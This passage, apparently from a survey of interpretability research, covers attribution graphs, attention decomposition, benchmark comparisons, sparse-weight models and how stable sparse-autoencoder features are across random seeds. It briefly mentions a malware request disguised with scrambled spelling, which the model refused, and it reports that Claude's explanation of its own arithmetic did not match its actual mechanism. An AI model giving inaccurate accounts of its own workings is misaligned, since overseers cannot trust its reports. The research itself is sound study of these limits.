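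Some of the measured effects on other features were certain to agree with the graph. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so adding its changed output at each one could count the same effect several times. To avoid this, the experimenters calculate the new MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, fix them, and let the model respond only after that range. Any feature that reads from the residual stream within the range must then change as the graph's direct edges predict. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the model's final answer as the most important evidence.

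### Adding 36 and 59

Addition allows a more exact description of the features. For each feature active at the equals sign, Ameisen and colleagues plotted its activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Within that range, the plot shows everything the feature responds to. On "calc: 36+59=", which Haiku completes with "95", the graph has two main paths:

| Path | Features for the two numbers | Features for the combination | Features for the sum |
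|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate size | Near 36, near 60 | About 36 plus about 60 | Near 92 |
| Last digit | Ends in 6, ends in 9 | 6 plus 9 | Ends in 5 |

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two rough results together give an exact answer.

The third column is a memorised lookup table, and there is a mathematical reason for the extra step. Suppose a feature's input is the sum of one contribution from each number, f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y). Then:

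f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" would need both terms on the left to exceed its threshold. At least one term on the right would then also exceed it, so the feature would respond wrongly to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model can avoid this by first detecting particular combinations of digits. The features for "ends in 5" then receive input from several combinations, such as 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

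To test whether the paths are separate, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features in the original model. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features weakened the whole last-digit path but left the approximate-size path mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of the two numbers affected the approximate-size path but not the last digit. These results support the division into two paths, but the graph predicts the new answers less well. The 8 in 98 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the remaining 9 had been added to itself. Suppressing "ends in 9" should then give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91.

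The lookup feature for 6 + 9 also works outside arithmetic prompts. It is active when Haiku predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960. The predicted year is 1995, or 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. An attribution graph covers only one prompt, so this result is valuable evidence that the feature plays the same role in very different text.

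When asked how it got 95, Claude described the standard method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same lookup and approximate-size features as before, so the description doesn't match the mechanism the researchers found.

Even in this simple domain, Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled many features when they relied only on example texts. For instance, they labelled a 6 + 9 feature as a feature for sums ending in 5. Features for Texas or for harmful requests have no equivalent of the 10,000-sum plot, so similar mistakes would be harder to notice.

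### How well the graphs match the model

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over all nodes in proportion to their influence. Suppose a token activates a feature, which promotes the answer, and errors supply 20% of the input at both steps. The completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, because it counts only the influence that starts from the token.

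On a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. Ordinary transcoders scored 0.37 and 0.78. So even in the better graph, 39% of the influence on the answer started from error nodes. Pruning also lowers completeness. For one acronym prompt, the completeness score was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes and 0.70 for the default graph with 55. The small diagrams in the case studies leave out still more. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't score them because the diagrams omit necessary but uninteresting parts.

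Unusual inputs can make a graph useless. When a user hid a request for malware behind scrambled spelling and capitals, Haiku refused, but almost every node at the scrambled tokens was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

Transcoders have improved somewhat since. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) fixes a budget of 360 active features per token and allocates it flexibly across the layers. Over 100 prompts, its average scores were 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness, compared with 0.577 and 0.894 for Per-Layer TopK, a version with the same budget. The gain is modest, and the scores measure how much the features cover, not whether they work as the original model does.

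To test that, Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the original model and measured the change in later features. Across 20 prompts, the influence between two features in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. The graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which features affect which. However, the experiment also fixed MLP outputs over a short range of layers, which guarantees some of the agreement.

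A harder test makes the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, then compares all the downstream effects. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew with every further layer, so a claim about two features a few layers apart is safer than one about a long chain. The size of the response diverged more than its direction. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but matched the direction of the original response slightly worse and its size considerably worse, so reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether a transcoder copies the original mechanism.

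Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published cases from those successes and describe them as a biased sample. The cases show that certain mechanisms exist in Haiku, but not how common they are.

Graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar people suppress them. If the model wrongly treats a name as familiar, the suppressed features are an important part of the explanation but don't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin", which required matched prompts that attribution graphs don't otherwise need.

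### What frozen attention hides

Because attention is frozen, an attribution graph can show that a head moved information from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the source token. The method of Dunefsky and colleagues has the same drawback.

The omission is clearest for induction. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". In the graph, features at the earlier "Sally" connect directly to features that promote "Sally". The attention head attends to the earlier "Sally" because the word before it, "Aunt", matches the current word, but the graph omits this match. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could be seen as a step backwards here, because older methods had already explained induction.

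The graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War has the same problem. The correct option is "(B) 1945", and the graph traces the answer "B" to features at the tokens after "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Further investigation revealed three features that mark correct answers, and interventions showed that they play a crucial role. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that these features direct attention to the right option, but they say that much of this account is conjecture.

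The interventions on the original model don't fill this gap, because they also hold the attention patterns fixed. If suppressing a feature would normally make a head attend to different tokens, the experiment prevents that change.

### Tracing why a head attends

An attention score splits into contributions from pairs of features, as in the Othello-GPT experiments. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses these interactions to explain attention patterns and adds the results to attribution graphs. In the "Aunt Sally" example, this method should find a query feature for the current word "Aunt" paired with a key feature for "the previous word was Aunt".

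The number of feature pairs is a practical obstacle. With 235 active features at each of two positions, a single head can have up to 235² ≈ 55,000 pairs. Examining heads one at a time may also be the wrong approach, if several heads share one function and each head has several functions. This overlap is called attention superposition, by analogy with features spread over neurons.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace each attention layer with thousands of simpler heads, much as a transcoder replaces an MLP layer. Each new head reads and writes along a single direction, and only a few are active on any token. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 heads replace the 12 in each layer, with 64 active at a time. A head's output at position i is:

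zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the attention from position i to position j, and vⱼ is a single number read from position j. The terms of the sum show which earlier tokens activated the head.

One of these heads performs induction only for the word "you". Its keys respond to a "you" that followed a particular word, such as "thank", and its queries respond to that word when it occurs again. Two of the model's original heads share this function almost equally, so studying either one alone would reveal only part of the mechanism. About a quarter of the new heads correspond to several original heads.

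He et al. also found heads for arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B. On "36+62=", three heads carry information about the first number to the final position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. This combination of rough size and last-digit information resembles what Haiku uses, although the models and methods differ.

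The new heads are about as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoder features. In 24 comparisons across the layers of Pythia-160M, automated ratings favoured the heads in six, the features in three and neither in 15. But reducing the dimensions of the queries and keys made the replacement noticeably worse, so these remain complicated. Groups of heads also share the same queries and keys. Like a transcoder, the replacement may work differently from the original layer.

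*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) tries to simplify queries and keys directly by splitting the space they share into a few interpretable parts. A head attends strongly when a query and a key line up within one of these parts. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead changes the model, training GPT-2 further so that each head attends to fewer positions. Graphs of the altered model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to cover 90% of the attribution. These smaller graphs are easier to check by hand, but they describe the altered model, not the original GPT-2. Manual inspection is still useful, and *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for it that Anthropic published in May 2026.

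### Open tools and later uses

Haiku's weights aren't public, so outside researchers can use the method but can't repeat the experiments above. To help them use it, Anthropic released an open-source library, circuit-tracer, and graphs it had not yet analysed. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, then jointly published replications and extensions of the method. Goodfire also tested it on a simple, known mechanism, which let researchers compare the graph with the right answer.

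Training the transcoders is the most compute-intensive step. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours to train on one H100 GPU. One with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. *CLT-Forge* (2026) introduces an open library for training cross-layer transcoders at scale and building attribution graphs from them.

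Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku sometimes plans its rhymes. For example, features for "rabbit" were active before it wrote a line ending in that word. When they inserted features for a different word in 25 poems, the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* later used circuit-tracer to look for planning in other models. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, that study's criteria for planning are that a model must represent the future word before writing it, and that the representation must affect what the model writes. The second condition excludes features that predict a word without influencing the text.

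*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, which processes images as well as text. The paper uses an ordinary transcoder for each layer and still relies on human experts to turn the pruned graph into a circuit.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the same kind of graph to trace the score of a linear probe that detects a concept, rather than the logit of a token. The graph shows which features make the concept detectable on a given prompt, whether or not the model's output mentions it. As with any probe, testing whether the model uses the concept requires a separate intervention.

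## Dictionary features, neurons and sparse-weight models compared

Training a dictionary takes compute, and the dictionary still leaves part of every activation in an error term. It is worthwhile only if dictionary features do better than units the model already has, such as neurons. In most of the experiments so far, the researchers chose their own baselines. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods on the same models, prompts and scores.

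MIB has a circuit track, which compares ways of finding the edges that matter for a task, and a causal-variable track, which compares ways of splitting an activation into meaningful parts. The four main models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks include name completion, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. Every clean prompt has a fixed corrupted partner. A public leaderboard ranks submissions on a private test set.

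### Scoring circuits of every size

A single faithfulness score depends on how many edges the researcher kept. Mueller and colleagues instead measure faithfulness f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and estimate two areas. With k as the proportion of edges in the circuit, these are:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well, even if they outperform the full model. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is 0 if circuits of every size match the full model, and it penalises circuits that outperform it. If f were 1.5 over half the range and 1 over the rest, CPR would be 1.25 and CMD 0.25.

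Small circuits hardly affect either score. If a method's circuits failed completely below 10% of the edges and matched the model perfectly above that, its CMD would be only 0.1. A low CMD therefore doesn't show that a method finds circuits small enough to read. These are some of the CMD scores:

| Method | Name completion, GPT-2 small | Name completion, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
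|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run | Not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG had the best average on both measures, followed closely by EAP and a mask-learning method. Patching each edge individually did well in GPT-2 small but badly in Qwen. This method is so slow that Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer prompts, and the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many at once. Circuits made of whole nodes scored poorly, partly because keeping a node counts as keeping all its outgoing edges.

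Later entries have improved on some of these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams entered eight circuit methods. Nikankin and colleagues recalculated the EAP-IG scores on resampled prompts and dropped edges whose sign was inconsistent. Together with two other changes to edge selection, this lowered the CMD for name completion to 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Qwen. But on the colour questions in Llama, their method scored 0.45, compared with 0.14 for ordinary EAP-IG. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores from several search methods, which raised CPR for name completion in GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 2.43.

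*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares newer methods on MIB's public test data, using circuits made of whole components. Across twelve combinations of model and task, its own method averaged a CMD of about 0.24, compared with 0.92 for MAttr. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits exceeded the full model's performance, so the ranking of the two methods depends on which score is used.

### Looking for known variables

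The causal-variable track starts from a hypothesis about what the model computes. For addition, the hypothesis is that the model carries the 1. There is a 1 to carry in 17 + 25 but not in 30 + 47. If a researcher takes only the part of the activation that stores the carry and patches it from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, as in causal abstraction.

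Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns its directions from labelled examples of the variable. The benchmark also tests single entries of the activation vector, principal components and features from public sparse autoencoders. For these three, a mask trained on the same labels chooses which units to swap. The simplest baseline swaps the whole vector. The table gives average accuracy over the layers in per cent, with the best layer in brackets:

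| Variable and model | DAS | Vector entries | Principal components | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer to a colour question, Gemma-2 2B | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Position of the right answer to an easier science question, Llama-3.1 8B | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Continent of a city, Gemma-2 2B | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
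| Country of a city, Llama-3.1 8B | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Carry in addition, Llama-3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

The autoencoder features generally did no better than raw vector entries and often did worse. Mueller and colleagues call these entries neurons, but in these tests they come from the residual stream, which makes them a rather weak baseline. DAS did best overall, as expected, since it is the only method that builds its directions from the labels. Every method did poorly on the carry, but the models may not carry at all. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, seems to add with lookup features.

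Defenders of dictionaries reply that this is the wrong job for a dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Peng and colleagues that makes this argument in its title, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. Anyone who can label a variable in advance can train DAS on it, or build a supervised dictionary like the one Makelov and colleagues used. A learned dictionary is meant to find variables nobody has thought of, which MIB doesn't test. The reply is reasonable, but it concedes that learned dictionaries are the wrong tool for many circuit experiments, which use features to test mechanisms that researchers already suspect. It also needs evidence that dictionaries reveal things that a search through neurons would miss.

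### Verb agreement with MLP neurons

Marks and colleagues found that verb agreement takes far more neurons than dictionary features, but they counted entries of each layer's output as neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with the neurons inside the MLP layers, using each neuron's activation after the non-linearity and before the matrix that produces the layer's output. The non-linearity acts on each of these neurons separately, which is some reason to expect features to line up with them.

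Their main experiment used Llama-3.1 8B, the same four sentence structures and a public set of sparse autoencoders. They found each circuit on 300 prompt pairs and tested it on 40 others with mean ablation. The autoencoder circuits could include error terms as nodes. With integrated gradients, circuits of inner neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output entries, but somewhat larger than circuits of features.

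Switching the attribution method to RelP, which needs one backward pass instead of ten, closed the remaining gap. RelP is attribution patching on a simplified model. Like attribution graphs, it freezes the normalisation scales and attention patterns, but it also freezes the curved part of each MLP's non-linearity.

RelP needs one more correction because each of Llama's MLP neurons multiplies two numbers. If these are 2 and 3, the activation is 6. The gradient for each number is the other number, so multiplying each number by its gradient gives a credit of 6 for each, and the total of 12 is twice the activation. RelP halves the gradient at every such multiplication, so each number gets a credit of 3 and the total is 6. Without this rule, credit would double each time a path went through an MLP layer.

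With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, roughly the same as a feature circuit of that size. Inner neurons also did well when the search had no corrupted prompts. In Gemma-2 2B and 9B, they nearly matched the autoencoder features, and a wider dictionary made little difference. RelP helps less with larger components. Its average CMD on MIB's five tasks for Llama was 0.08, the same as plain EAP's.

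### What the neuron result leaves of the case for dictionaries

The experiment shows that circuit size is not a reason to prefer dictionaries over neurons on this task, at least for MLP layers. Neurons also have the advantage of reproducing the layer exactly, with no error term and no extra training. But two circuits of 200 nodes can differ greatly in how easy they are to understand.

Some of the agreement neurons have clear roles. One in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages. Another, in layer 30, is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns, so its meaning depends on its sign. The automatic descriptions often make the neurons seem less interpretable than they are. For example, one neuron's negative activations mark plural subjects in English, but the automatic description of those activations is "direct references to objects or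 concepts". Marks and colleagues' human ratings favoured features by a wide margin, but someone would need to repeat that comparison with inner neurons.

The number of edges is a bigger obstacle to understanding a circuit. Arora and colleagues started from 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

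They also traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, this time in the chat version of Llama-3.1 8B. The search found 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had described in Haiku, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. On a set of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

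This is good evidence that neurons can reveal intermediate steps, but weaker evidence that a researcher would have found those steps unaided, because the groups were known in advance and 234 of the neurons are missing from the summary. Arora and colleagues recommend that any new dictionary method include inner neurons as a baseline. They point out that Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders only with neurons chosen by how active they were, not by attribution. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the clarity of Anthropic's graphs comes from the transcoders and how much from the tracing.

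### Training models with few weights

Another approach is to train a model whose own parts are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while keeping most of the weights at zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the number. Zeroed weights still receive gradients, so a weight can return if an update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, so each neuron connects to few others. They also limited activations so that about a quarter are non-zero.

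To compare circuits, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. The nodes are much finer than attention heads and include single neurons, single channels within a head, and single entries that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Every non-zero weight between two nodes is an edge. For each task, they found a small circuit by learning a mask that selects which nodes to keep and mean-ablating the rest. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

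For any given performance target, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Removing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the rest of the model couldn't easily compensate.

The clearest example closes a string of text in Python, which must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges:

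1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes positive on either kind of opening mark. A second neuron is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value.
3. The final token has a constant positive query, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.
4. The sign of the copied value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

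Unlike an attribution graph, this explanation includes why the head attends where it does. The two neurons, the key channel and the value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine. Gao and colleagues therefore think someone could have understood the circuit without choosing the task first. They also found that some, but not all, of its nodes keep the same meaning on ordinary code.

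A second circuit, which closes nested lists, led to a successful prediction. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens, and a later head treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The prediction tests the explanation better than circuit size does, because it follows from what the parts compute.

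The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, for both training and use. Setting more weights to zero in a model with a fixed total number of weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A wider model improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

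The worked examples also make the method look somewhat better than it is. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple, spent about a day on each and removed some unnecessary nodes by hand. In the list circuit, they left out parts with another 1,217 edges. They say full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, since mean ablation is an imperfect test.

A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), looks at single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in the dense model Pythia-70M.

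Gao and colleagues applied the method to an existing dense model by training a sparse model beside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on when a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, and the sparse model, like a transcoder, may not compute the answer as the original does. Each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, so this approach also relies on dictionaries.

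### Dictionaries from different random seeds

A model's neurons are fixed once its training ends, but its dictionary features depend on another round of training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how much the random starting weights matter. They trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They then matched the features of two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

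Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features, trained from different random seeds on an MLP layer in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 features shared 30%. Comparing dictionaries from more seeds increased the share of features with a match only slowly. Among nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the others.

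Some unmatched features are meaningful. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted when it is active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other dictionary, with a similarity of only 0.10, responds to small groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher with only that other dictionary might never have learned that the model represents such citations. On average, though, features found across more seeds were easier to interpret.

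The proportion of shared features was lower for larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, like those of Cunningham and colleagues, were more stable than the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features. Earlier studies had found more than 90% overlap in GPT-2, but they used smaller ReLU dictionaries.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a list of the features the model uses. If patching a feature in the original model changes the answer, that direction affects the answer whatever seed the dictionary was trained with. But the choice of that direction over another as a node in the circuit depends partly on the dictionary. A second dictionary could give an equally faithful circuit with different nodes, much as repeated searches can return different edges.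 Calling a feature circuit the model's own therefore requires evidence that its main nodes reappear with other seeds. Paulo and Belrose compared dictionaries, not circuits, so their results don't show how much a circuit would change.

### How much the unstable features matter

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reply so far. It estimated how likely each feature was to reappear with a new seed, across several models, layers and types of autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface details of the text. A circuit search keeps the features with the largest effects, so it may mostly select stable ones.

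Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that unstable features can describe something real. For example, one dictionary might contain the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The highest similarity between a direction in the first and one in the second is about 0.67, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space. A researcher could treat the whole space as one node and patch all of it at once. The circuit would then depend less on the seed, but the node would be harder to label than a single direction.

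*PhysSAE* (2026) reports a loosely similar result for networks that solve physics equations. Features from different autoencoder seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35, while a measure of where the causal effects are concentrated stayed stable. The measure was stable across retrained networks, not across dictionaries, so the result supports the reply only indirectly.

Stability can also depend heavily on how many features the autoencoder uses at a time. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when it used 64, 56% when it used 128, and almost none when it used 256. Six statistics from a single training run predicted which features were stable with an area under the curve of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for how often a feature was active. A researcher could use these predictions to flag doubtful nodes in a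 circuit without training more dictionaries. Other researchers are trying to make the dictionaries themselves more consistent. For example, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) proposes adding a penalty on the autoencoder's weights.
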